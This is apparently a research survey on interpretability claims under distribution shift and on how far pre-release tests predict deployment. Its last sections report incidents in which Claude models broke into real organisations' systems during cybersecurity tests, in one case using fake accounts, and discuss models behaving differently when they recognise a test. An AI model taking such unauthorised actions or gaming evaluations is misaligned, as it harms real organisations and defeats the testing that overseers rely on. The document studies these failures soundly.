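Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, moved circuits between versions of the same task. In one task, the prompt lists objects and the boxes that hold them, then asks what is in one of the boxes. The versions change the wording, the complexity or the subject matter but keep the rule that determines the answer. For each version, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit, which they then tested on 200 prompts from another version. Their score is

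faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)).

Here m measures how much more strongly the model predicts the correct answer than an incorrect one. In the empty circuit, every component's activity is taken from a different prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit.

Of 136 pairs of versions tested across GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both circuits transferred in 43, only one in 86, and neither in 7. Any shortfall beyond sampling noise counted as a failure, so some failures may be minor, but others were large. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The rate of transfer also depends on the task. All nine pairs from a task of continuing repeated sequences transferred in both directions,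 but 101 of the 136 pairs came from the box task.

The comparison between list positions is close to a test of symmetry. Swapping the first and eighth entries turns a question about the first object into one about the eighth without changing the correct answer, so the task has a symmetry that the circuit lacks. Other versions of the task, such as those with passive instead of active wording, test distribution shift in general. The researchers chose tasks that each model could do reasonably well, so none of these results shows a network failing.

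A circuit can score well on mixed data by combining separate mechanisms for each task. Rai and colleagues combined arithmetic prompts and box prompts in equal numbers and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits for each task alone (0.92 and 0.60). Yet the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 per cent were in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the arithmetic one, 55 per cent only in the box one and 2 per cent in neither, so the mixed circuit was mostly two circuits side by side. A data set that asks about a random list position could hide position-specific mechanisms in the same way.

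The wrong circuit can also get the better faithfulness score on the original data. To test a circuit, researchers replace the activity outside it, so the components inside receive inputs they would not get in the intact network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same automated method on four language-model tasks. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then used separate prompts to measure how well it reproduced the model's behaviour. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the behaviour less well.

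The choice of replacement activity greatly affects how circuits are ranked. Geng and colleagues randomly exchanged components of published circuits for others. One circuit completes a range of years, where the second year must be later than the first. For this circuit, the worse of two versions scored better in 4.4 per cent of pairs when the replacement activity came from other prompts, and in 53.4 per cent when it was set to zero. In the pairs ranked wrongly using zeros, the version that scored better was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate. These results support Redwood Research's preference for resampling. Geng and colleagues also selected 100 persistent ranking errors and restored some of the intact model's signals, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. Altered inputs therefore contribute to these errors, but because the cases were selected, 96 per cent is not an estimate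 for all errors.

Their measure of behaviour also replaces activity outside the circuit. It counts answers, so a tiny change in probabilities can register as a flipped answer while a larger one goes undetected. When they resampled activity for both measurements, the wrongly preferred edited circuits were only 1.2 to 4.0 points worse on average in the four language-model tasks. All the prompts for a task came from the same distribution, so the study tests neither a symmetry nor an input shift. It does weaken the case for using a faithfulness score to choose between two circuits before any shift occurs.

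Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a different weakness, which is that small changes to a data set can change the circuit that a method finds. They run the method on many random subsamples and keep only components that appear in nearly all the resulting circuits. Suppose they delete each example with probability p, and a component appears in more than a share τ of the circuits. Editing r examples can affect a subsample only if at least one of those examples survives deletion, which has probability 1 − pʳ. The component's share can fall by no more than this, so it keeps a majority whenever

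pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers any five edits.

Anani and colleagues also tested image circuits on shifted data sets, including ones with corrupted and unusual pictures. Their circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate than ordinary circuits and had up to 41 per cent fewer neurons. The guarantee does not cover these results, because replacing a whole data set takes far more than five edits.

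A certified circuit can also depend on a symmetry of its data. Suppose a network does full least squares and every prompt is square, with inputs at (±1, ±1). Every subsample then contains only square prompts as well. The network has a component that inverts S, the matrix recording the spread of the inputs, but mean ablation always makes this component look unnecessary on square prompts, so the certified circuit omits it. The guarantee would still cover a data set with five rectangular prompts added, although the circuit gives wrong answers on those five.

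### Feature dictionaries on shifted and symmetric data

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the set of directions it learns. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse how a shift in the data, such as a change of language, affects the dictionary. They summarise the activity h by the matrix M = E[hhᵀ] and compare the r strongest directions of M on the new data with those of the dictionary.

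For example, suppose a layer has two dimensions, and its activity on the training data has a mean square of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A dictionary limited to one direction would store the first axis and lose 1. If the new data exchange the two values, the same dictionary loses 4, while the best single direction would lose only 1. Lim and colleagues prove that this extra loss satisfies

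(γ/2) Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) Δ².

Δ is the distance between the projections onto the two sets of directions. λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M on the new data, and γ is the gap between its r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues. In the example, γ and λ₁ − λ_d are both 3 and Δ² is 2, so both bounds equal the actual extra loss of 3.

The result requires γ to be positive, so it does not apply to isotropic activity, where every direction is equally strong. The matrix M also cannot be used to detect a shift that leaves it unchanged, such as replacing Gaussian activity with random vectors of +1s and −1s. Lim and colleagues propose rotating the dictionary towards the strongest directions in the new data and then refitting it. In their tests of whether features cause the model's behaviour, this matched or beat retraining on the new data. They point out that a feature's meaning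 may change, because its direction changes even though its strength on a given input stays the same.

In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) study data with a known symmetry. If a layer responds differently to a triangle in each orientation, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need a separate direction for each. Their version uses the same feature strengths for every orientation and a learned matrix that turns the layer's activity for a picture into its activity for the rotated picture. For synthetic pictures of shapes, these matrices explained more than 97 per cent of the variation that rotation caused in three networks.

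In a toy test with known features, the symmetric dictionaries reconstructed activity less accurately than ordinary ones, but they recovered the true features better when many features shared the available dimensions. On the pictures of shapes, classifiers that used the symmetric dictionaries were also more accurate on average across 180 questions about which shapes were present, where they were and which way they faced. On symmetric data, the dictionary with lower reconstruction error can be the less useful one. These experiments build a symmetry into the explanation, so they don't test what happens when the data no longer have that symmetry.

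### A failure at unseen positions

An explanation is most useful for predicting failures when it identifies the step that will fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) analyses a two-layer transformer with 104,448 weights that computes the nesting depth at each position in a sequence of three types of bracket. One attention unit counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, then averages over all positions so far. A depth of 3 gives an average of 0.15 after 20 brackets but only 0.05 after 60. To recover the depth, the next step uses learned thresholds to undo the division by position.

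When McCann trained the network on sequences of 2 to 62 brackets, it reported the depth correctly 99.99 per cent of the time on sequences of 50 to 60. When the training sequences had at most 48 brackets, accuracy on the same test sequences fell to about 95 per cent. McCann attributes the errors to the thresholds, which the network learned only for the positions it had seen. If the 95 per cent is an average over all positions and accuracy at the first 48 stayed almost perfect, the network was wrong at about two in five of the new positions.

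This is a shift to unfamiliar positions rather than the loss of a symmetry, but it still shows how much detail an explanation needs. The explanation "average the brackets, then multiply by the position" predicts perfect accuracy at any length. If the second step instead uses thresholds learned for positions up to 48, the explanation predicts errors from position 49.

### Several explanations for the same data

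Many different explanations may agree perfectly with the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks with few enough circuits to list. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that, when run alone, gave the right answer on all the test data. On average, they found 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

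The median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. It fell when a network was trained on several logic functions at once, but going beyond four functions did not lower it further. No network had exactly one interpretation of this kind, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one.

More data from the same task can't resolve the ambiguity in the XOR case, because two bits allow only four inputs (apart from the small random noise the researchers added). In other cases, the symmetry of the data causes the ambiguity. On square prompts, one step of gradient descent and full least squares give the same prediction for every query, but on the rectangular prompt with corners (±2, ±0.5), one step gives 4.25 where least squares gives 2.

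Two explanations can also differ only in their coordinates. McCann trained a dictionary on one copy of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and applied it to eight copies trained from other random starting weights. At most internal layers, the dictionary reconstructed their activity worse than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of copies at each layer, the same dictionary explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The feature directions in these copies therefore differ mostly by a rotation, which is a symmetry between networks and is unrelated to any change in the data.

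Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique. Someone who only wants to predict a network's output could use any of the 85 circuits, as long as they all agree on the inputs of interest, but the choice matters when the circuits disagree on new inputs.

### Causes, symmetries and controlled shifts

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that a claim about a network should specify the quantity it is about, the interventions used to measure that quantity, and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They separate evidence of correlation from evidence that an intervention changes the output, and both from claims about what would have happened on a particular input. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They caution that verbs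 such as "encodes" may be conventional in the field.

In one of their examples, the method can't recover sentiment and topic separately if the two always change together in the data. The square prompts have the same problem, because S never changes.

In 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed judging interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues read this as a version of the view that an explanation only has to be useful. They answer that success on one task carries over to another only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the first and fail on the second. This answer is convincing when people intend to use a network on new data. But proofs that an explanation is unique need assumptions about how the data vary. Méloux and colleagues suspect that such assumptions may be unrealistic, though stating them at least lets people know what to check.

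*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses "symmetry" for a relation between a network and the person who wants to understand it. None of the conditions for this relation requires the data to be symmetric. The central condition is that the person can predict the network's output. Translating an input into human terms and applying the person's rule must give the same result as running the network and translating its output. The other conditions require the network to discard irrelevant information, use variables that match human concepts, and have a form that the person can reason about, such as a linear rule.

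Joshi and colleagues object that this framework does not explain how a broken symmetry leads to a practical failure, and that it may miss important structure that doesn't fit human concepts. Barbiero and colleagues partly answer the first objection by using their conditions to rule out particular methods, including many that score the importance of individual pixels. They could answer the second by pointing out that their definition is relative to a user, and a user can't make predictions from an explanation they can't follow.

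The definition also depends on the input distribution more than it appears to. Barbiero and colleagues state the condition about irrelevant information in terms of mutual information, which varies with the distribution. For a network that does least squares, S carries no information when every prompt is square, so a summary without S meets the condition, but it no longer does when half the prompts are rectangular. Checking every possible input would avoid this problem, but even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels have about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to check.

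Biderman and colleagues recommend testing explanations under controlled shifts in the data that preserve the proposed mechanism and break competing shortcuts. They cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which neurons of the language model BERT seemed to encode simple concepts, partly because the data sets were narrow. Such testing is difficult because there are unlimited shifts to try. A mechanism may also fail under some shifts even if the explanation of it is correct.

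The second difficulty disappears if the test is whether the explanation predicts the network's behaviour, including its errors, as Biderman and colleagues ask. The formula for Zhang and colleagues' layer passes this test on rectangular prompts because it predicts the network's wrong answer of 4.25. The explanation can also help researchers choose which shifts to test, since it identifies a constant they can change on its own. The explanation may still fail on untested shifts, particularly those that affect a part of the network it omits.

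### A form for stating a claim

These positions are compatible, and together with the experiments they suggest what a claim about a mechanism should include. It should name the behaviour and the input distribution on which it was measured. A mechanism rarely needs every detail of that distribution, so the claim should also give the weakest property known to be sufficient and the step of the mechanism that uses it. Finally, it should state the size of the error, the distribution shifts that researchers have tested, and a prediction of failure specific enough to test.

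The claim "this network performs gradient descent" omits most of this. The table shows what different versions of the claim predict when the hidden weights and the query are both (1, 1), where the correct answer is 2.

| Procedure | Square prompt | Rectangular prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step of size 1 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Two gradient steps of size 1 | 2 | −7.56 |
| Ten gradient steps of size 0.2 | 1.79 | 1.40 |
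| Least squares | 2 | 2 |

On the square prompt, the one-step procedure, the two-step procedure and least squares are indistinguishable. On the rectangle, the two-step procedure is further from the truth than the one-step procedure, because a step of size 1 overshoots along the stretched axis and the second step makes the overshoot worse. A claim about gradient descent therefore has to specify the number and size of the steps before we can use it to predict anything about new data.

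For Zhang and colleagues' layer, with 20-dimensional inputs and 100 examples per prompt, a full statement could look like this.

| Part of the claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Predicts the missing number when the examples follow a linear rule |
| Distribution | Independent standard Gaussian inputs, with no noise in the labels |
| Weakest known property | The average of xxᵀ in each prompt is close to the identity |
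| Step that uses it | Multiplies the average of yx by a stored 0.83 instead of by the inverse of that matrix |
| Error | On average, 17.4 per cent of the variance of the correct answer |
| Shifts checked by calculation | New linear rules are harmless, as are inputs of ±1; stretching and rescaling are not |
| Predicted failure | Doubling every input raises the average prediction from 0.83 to 3.3 times the correct value |

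The layer computes one gradient step on every prompt, but that step solves the regression only on prompts with the stated property.

For the larger transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained, the behaviour and some of the tested shifts are known, but the step is not. Leaving that row empty shows that the claim is about behaviour and not yet about a mechanism. A property in the table may also turn out to be stronger than necessary, as with the 10-parameter AlgoZoo network, which has the same error rate on every rotationally invariant distribution, not just the Gaussian.

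### When the data are ordinary text

Natural language text as a whole may have no symmetry that anyone can write down. For example, reordering words, or even paragraphs, usually turns likely text into unlikely text. The row for the weakest property might therefore stay empty for most language models.

An explanation can depend on a property of the data other than a symmetry. For example, the regression layer needs only a condition on the average of xxᵀ, and Lim and colleagues estimate a similar matrix from a language model's activity without labels. When researchers make a claim about an internal step, they could state a condition on the activity that reaches that step, which they can measure even if they can't describe the distribution of the text.

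The data sets that researchers use to find circuits also tend to be more symmetric than ordinary text. In one standard task, a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave something away, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. If researchers fill in the names at random from a list, exchanging any two names on the list leaves the distribution of prompts unchanged. Ordinary text lacks this symmetry because some names are far more common than others and appear in different contexts. Since researchers build the symmetry into the data set, they can easily write it down, and they can break it by making one name much more frequent or by always mentioning the recipient first.

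Lawrence and colleagues' classifier test could help with less obvious cases. Researchers could swap names in half of a set of real sentences and train a classifier to identify the changed half. High accuracy would show that the symmetry is absent from real text, but not whether the model's mechanism relies on that symmetry.

For many behaviours, the weakest property of the data under which the explanation holds will remain unknown. The claim then covers only the data set on which researchers tested it, and applying it to other data is a guess that needs separate evidence.

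### A classifier with symmetry enforced at every layer

Lutz and colleagues had unusually good conditions for finding an explanation because they chose the training distribution and knew its symmetries. Each prompt had 64 examples with seven-dimensional standard Gaussian inputs. Three random directions defined the classes, and each input belonged to the class whose direction it matched best.

The rule they extracted from the constrained networks, whose layers worked under random permutations, uses repeated averaging. If the rows of X are the examples' inputs and the rows of Y are their labels, each layer computes

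A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ),

which gives each example's attention to the others, and then updates

X ← X + α′AX and Y ← Y + γ′AY.

The full rule also subtracts the average across classes from the labels. Examples with similar inputs and the same label pull one another together, so the classes move apart. The query moves with the examples it resembles and gradually takes on their label. The rule's outputs match those of the original, unconstrained network with an R² of about 0.9.

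This is good evidence about the training distribution. The constrained and original networks also responded similarly to small changes in the query (a rank correlation above 0.95) and relied on similar examples (about 0.8). Their averaged predictions matched closely (R² above 0.98), but this is weaker evidence about any single network, because averaging over training runs tends to cancel the networks' individual peculiarities, as it did in Gerken and Kessel's ensembles.

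Lutz and colleagues also trained new networks on related tasks. In one, 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, and in another each input belonged to the class with the nearest centre. The same weight pattern appeared in both. The rule also implied that unlabelled examples could help. With eight labelled examples, adding up to 120 unlabelled ones raised a retrained network's accuracy from about 75 per cent to more than 80 per cent. These results confirm predictions about what training produces on other distributions, but they do not establish that the original network follows the rule on inputs unlike its own training data.

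The extracted weights may depend on a symmetry that Lutz and colleagues did not enforce. A matrix that treats all coordinates alike under permutation has the form

aI + b11ᵀ,

where 1 is the vector of ones. The rule has b = 0 for the inputs. Permutation symmetry allows any b, but for rotationally invariant data the direction (1, …, 1) is no different from any other, which is a likely reason why b vanished. If every coordinate had a positive mean, training might produce a different b, and the published rule would then leave out a term.

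Stretched inputs could also reveal differences between the original network and its constrained version. Suppose the original network's attention gives the first coordinate a weight of 1.1α and every other coordinate a weight of α. Its attention score for two inputs x and x′ then differs from the rule's by 0.1αx₁x₁′, which may hardly affect the predictions on standard inputs. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of five in both inputs makes this difference 25 times as large, while stretching any other coordinate leaves it unchanged.

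Researchers could test this by stretching each of the seven coordinates in turn. The constrained network must have the same average accuracy in all seven cases, because its random permutations treat the coordinates alike, but the original network's accuracy could vary. If the original's accuracy were also the same in all seven cases, and its answers still matched the constrained network's on each prompt, the extracted rule would have support beyond the training distribution. Unequal accuracies would mean that enforcing the symmetry had removed part of the original mechanism that matters on stretched inputs.

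## What tests before release can say about deployment

Nobody can yet explain a whole language model the way Lutz and colleagues explain their small classifiers, so developers rely largely on tests when they decide whether to release one. Test results are evidence about *deployment*, when people use the model for real work, only if deployment cases resemble the test cases. The usual statistical guarantees require a specific kind of resemblance called exchangeability.

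### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of cases, and testers try it on 3,000 independent cases. The chance that every run is clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

A model that misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of cases or more has less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 test runs without misbehaving. After 3,000 clean runs, statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is over many uses, not the probability that this particular model is safe.

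This calculation assumes that p is the same in tests and in deployment. A symmetry argument shows the effect of that assumption. If the outcomes of the 3,000 tests and the first deployment case after them are exchangeable, and exactly one of the 3,001 is a failure, that failure is equally likely to be in any position, so it comes last with probability 1/3,001. Before testing starts, the chance that the model will pass every test and then fail its first deployment case is therefore at most 1 in 3,001.

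The argument doesn't require knowing how the model works, but it fails without the symmetry. A model that misbehaves whenever a request contains real bank details can pass all 3,000 tests if none of them contains such details.

Repeated tests also weaken the bound. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, there are only 30 independent results. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

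Real failures can be clustered in this way. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, reported that in 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests, it had found three incidents in which a model broke into real organisations' systems. According to its later account, these involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had an 88 per cent chance of missing all six. But all six took place in test environments built by one outside company, and four were runs of the same exercise, so they were far from independent.

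### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a network's single estimate into a range that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. Suppose a network estimates how many days patients will stay in hospital. Researchers compare its estimates with the actual stays of 99 patients whose data they didn't use in training, and sort the 99 errors by size. For the next patient, they report the network's estimate plus or minus the 90th smallest error.

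If all 100 patients are exchangeable, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true length of stay. This guarantee holds even if the network is poor, though the ranges will then be wide.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *WATCH* that the guarantee holds on average over the draw of past and new cases. If one patient in ten has a rare disease, for example, the ranges could contain the right answer for only 45 per cent of those patients and 95 per cent of the others, and the average would still be 90 per cent.

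*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) extends the method to data that are not exchangeable. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the range contains the right answer with probability at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ).

Here α is the intended error rate, 0.1 in the hospital example. Z is the list of past cases followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is the same list with the new case and past case i swapped. The distance d is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Researchers choose a weight between 0 and 1 for each past case in advance, and w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases doesn't change the list's distribution, so every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the original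 guarantee.

Suppose there are 400 old cases with a distance of 0.3 and 100 recent ones with a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, the sum is (400 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.02)/501 = 0.24, and the guarantee falls from 90 to 66 per cent. Reducing the weight of each old case to 0.05 raises the guarantee to 83 per cent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, likewise suggests giving more weight to recent data.

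The difficulty is that nobody knows these distances before deployment. Anyone who relies on the formula is assuming that the weighted sum is small.

An exact correction is possible if the mix of inputs changes by a known amount and the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each test case by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability in use divided by its probability in testing. If elderly patients make up 20 per cent of the test cases but 50 per cent of patients in use, each elderly test patient gets a weight of 2.5 and each younger one gets 0.625. This can't help if the tests included no elderly patients, because there are no elderly cases to weight.

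### Betting against exchangeability

After release, developers can test whether new cases are still exchangeable with the old ones. For each new case, they compute a *conformal p-value*, the share of errors so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as it. A random number breaks ties, including the new error's tie with itself, so if the newest of 100 errors is the largest, its p-value is between 0 and 0.01. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) explain in *Retrain or not retrain* that if the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

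An imaginary gambler then bets that small p-values will come up too often. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by

0.5 p^(−0.5)

after each p-value. This is one of the power bets in *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (2018). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. The average multiplier for a uniform p-value is exactly 1, so the bet is fair as long as the data are exchangeable. A stake that is fair in this sense is called a *test martingale*.

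The table follows five patients whose p-values are mostly small.

| Patient | p-value | Multiplier | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 111.6 |

If the data are exchangeable, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the betting continues. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100, which happens with probability q. The gambler's average final stake is then at least 100q. Since the game is fair, that average cannot exceed the starting stake of 1, so q is at most 0.01. This result is called Ville's inequality, and developers can therefore check the stake after every case without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

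The gambler bets on p-values because no useful bet on the raw data is fair for all exchangeable sequences, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) notes. For example, suppose a bet on a coin toss multiplies the stake by a after heads and by b after tails. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, the bet is fair only if θa + (1 − θ)b = 1. This holds for every θ only if a and b are both 1, which means not betting. The ranks of the errors, by contrast, have the same distribution for every exchangeable source.

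The test is slow to detect a change that follows a long period without one. With uniform p-values, the stake typically shrinks by about 18 per cent per case, so after 100 cases it is about 4 billionths of its starting value. Raising it to 100 would then take 15 p-values of 0.01 in a row, compared with three at the start. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use CUSUM, which compares the stake with its lowest earlier value. With a threshold of 10,000, CUSUM guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 cases, so a false alarm may eventually come.

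Vovk and colleagues tried these tests on a change from white to red wine. They trained several methods on 1,000 white wines to predict quality scores, then ran each test on another 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. They used a different bet from the one above, but the same threshold of 100. The median alarm came at the 55th red wine when the test used a neural network's errors, counting overestimates and underestimates separately, and at the 29th when it used the distance from each wine's measurements to the nearest training wine.

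The quicker alarm can be worse, because it reacts to any unusual inputs, including ones that the network predicts well. An alarm based on errors reacts only if the errors change. In the wine experiments, the stake also grew fastest for the neural network, which lost the most accuracy from the change. But a test based on errors requires the right answers. A hospital learns how long each patient stayed, whereas someone has to read a language model's output to decide whether it misbehaved. The network would also have made predictions for about 55 red wines before the alarm, and some kinds of misbehaviour are unacceptable even once.

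Prinster and colleagues combine the two approaches. One test checks only the inputs, and a second also uses the correct answers. When the first detects a mild change, the second reweights past cases to account for it. In their simulated example, a network predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. A shift towards young adults raised no alarm in the second test, because the network had been trained on many such patients. The second test did raise an alarm when patients became much older, and when sepsis became more severe in children. In the case of the children, the input test raised no alarm, so the researchers could attribute the second test's alarm to a changed relation between age and risk.

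### Data sets that only look symmetric

Developers can also check the data for a symmetry before training. In October 2025, Lawrence and colleagues published a test that uses a classifier to distinguish a data set from a randomly transformed copy. They found strong asymmetries in every standard collection of molecules and three-dimensional shapes they examined. For QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small molecules, the classifier detected rotated copies 98.3 per cent of the time. The software that generated the molecules' shapes probably aligned them by default. For ModelNet40, which contains computer models of objects in 40 categories, the classifier was right 93.9 per cent of the time.

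Ignoring orientation in such data can reduce accuracy, since it may discard useful information and the network never needs to handle rotated inputs. On ModelNet40, a transformer trained on the original objects classified 78 per cent of the test objects correctly, while one trained on randomly rotated objects classified 62 per cent correctly. But for nearly all the properties of QM9 molecules, training on rotated copies helped or did little harm, even though the test molecules were aligned. In a smaller collection, QM7b, it roughly halved the error in predicting the dipole moment, a measure of how a molecule's electric charge is distributed.

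Lawrence and colleagues attribute the difference to whether orientation helps predict the answer. They tried to predict each answer from orientation alone, then did the same after rotating the data at random. For ModelNet40, the random rotations reduced accuracy from 12.5 to 8.9 per cent, so the original orientations carried information about the category. For three properties of QM9 molecules, the rotations increased the error by only 2 to 5 per cent. When the researchers turned the QM7b molecules so that every dipole pointed along the same axis, an ordinary network did better than an equivariant one because it could exploit the alignment.

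They prove that, for linear regression with an invariant correct answer, training on transformed copies reduces the expected error whenever there are enough examples for the number of features, even if the data are asymmetric. With more features than examples, training on the copies can increase the error when features that change under the transformation are strongly correlated with features that don't, because it stops the model from using the changing features as substitutes for the unchanging ones.

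The symmetry may also remain at a smaller scale. When the classifier was given only small neighbourhoods of atoms from the QM9 molecules, its accuracy fell to 65.9 per cent. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that this local symmetry may be why equivariant networks do well on these molecules, but they have not shown that it is.

Results on ModelNet40 also show the risk of relying on orientation. The transformer trained without rotations scored only 17 per cent on randomly rotated objects, against 62 per cent for the one trained with them. The first network is the better choice if people always supply aligned objects, but a test on aligned objects would not show how badly it does on rotated ones.

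### Harmless shifts and failures without a shift

A network can answer correctly when a symmetry is broken and wrongly when it holds. The table shows all four combinations of broken or intact symmetry and right or wrong answer, both for the network that estimates the share of ones in 100 shuffled bits from the first 20 and for the sepsis predictor.

| Symmetry | Answer | Counting 20 bits | Predicting sepsis |
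|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Right | A shuffled list with a typical start | A typical patient from the tested population |
| Holds | Wrong | A shuffled list that happens to start with 20 ones | A patient from the same population with a very rare condition |
| Broken | Right | The alternating list 0101… | Somewhat younger patients |
| Broken | Wrong | A sorted list | Much older patients |

A model can pass its tests and still fail many times in deployment, even if the symmetry holds in both. Suppose it misbehaves on one in 10,000 ordinary requests, both in tests and in deployment. It has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, but it would fail about 100 times in a million deployment requests. A test for distribution shift would not detect this problem, because the distribution is the same in tests and deployment.

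Misbehaviour that graders can't recognise is even harder to detect. If a model writes code with a subtle flaw at the same rate before and after release, tests can show no problem because graders miss the flaw, even when the test inputs are exchangeable with those in deployment. Exchangeability then guarantees only that graders will keep missing the flaw at about the same rate.

A check for one symmetry can also miss a distribution shift that preserves that symmetry. For example, doubling every input to Zhang and colleagues' regression layer leaves the input distribution rotationally invariant but makes every prediction four times the correct value.

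### Models told that they were in a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, the three from July and one its first search had missed. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

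Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Its testers had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real or simulated and that could not be solved within the permitted systems. The audit cases were therefore not exchangeable with the cases in which the models failed.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but one explanation is that the models relied on something that was nearly always true in training. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. This would resemble the regression layer's stored covariance, which was right in training but wrong in use, although the models' assumption would not come from a symmetry.

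Experiments suggest that a mistaken belief is at most part of the explanation. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. Unlike Mythos 5, it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness.

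Anthropic then built a simulated exercise with similar features and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates can't be converted into deployment rates, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often the necessary conditions arise in ordinary use. An 82 per cent failure rate would mean about eight failures per million tasks if those conditions arose in one task in 100,000, and 820 if they arose in one in 1,000.

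The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated. The results therefore don't show what these models would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation. More runs of the same exercise would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't answer that question.

A separate incident occurred in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement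 may carry over to deployment if it came from training, but it may disappear outside tests if it came from the models recognising that they were being tested.

A model that recognises tests is classifying cases as tests or real use. This breaks the symmetry between testing and deployment only if the model acts on the difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. If a model were perfectly invariant, its test results would still apply to deployment even if it recognised every test, provided the tests matched real cases in other respects.

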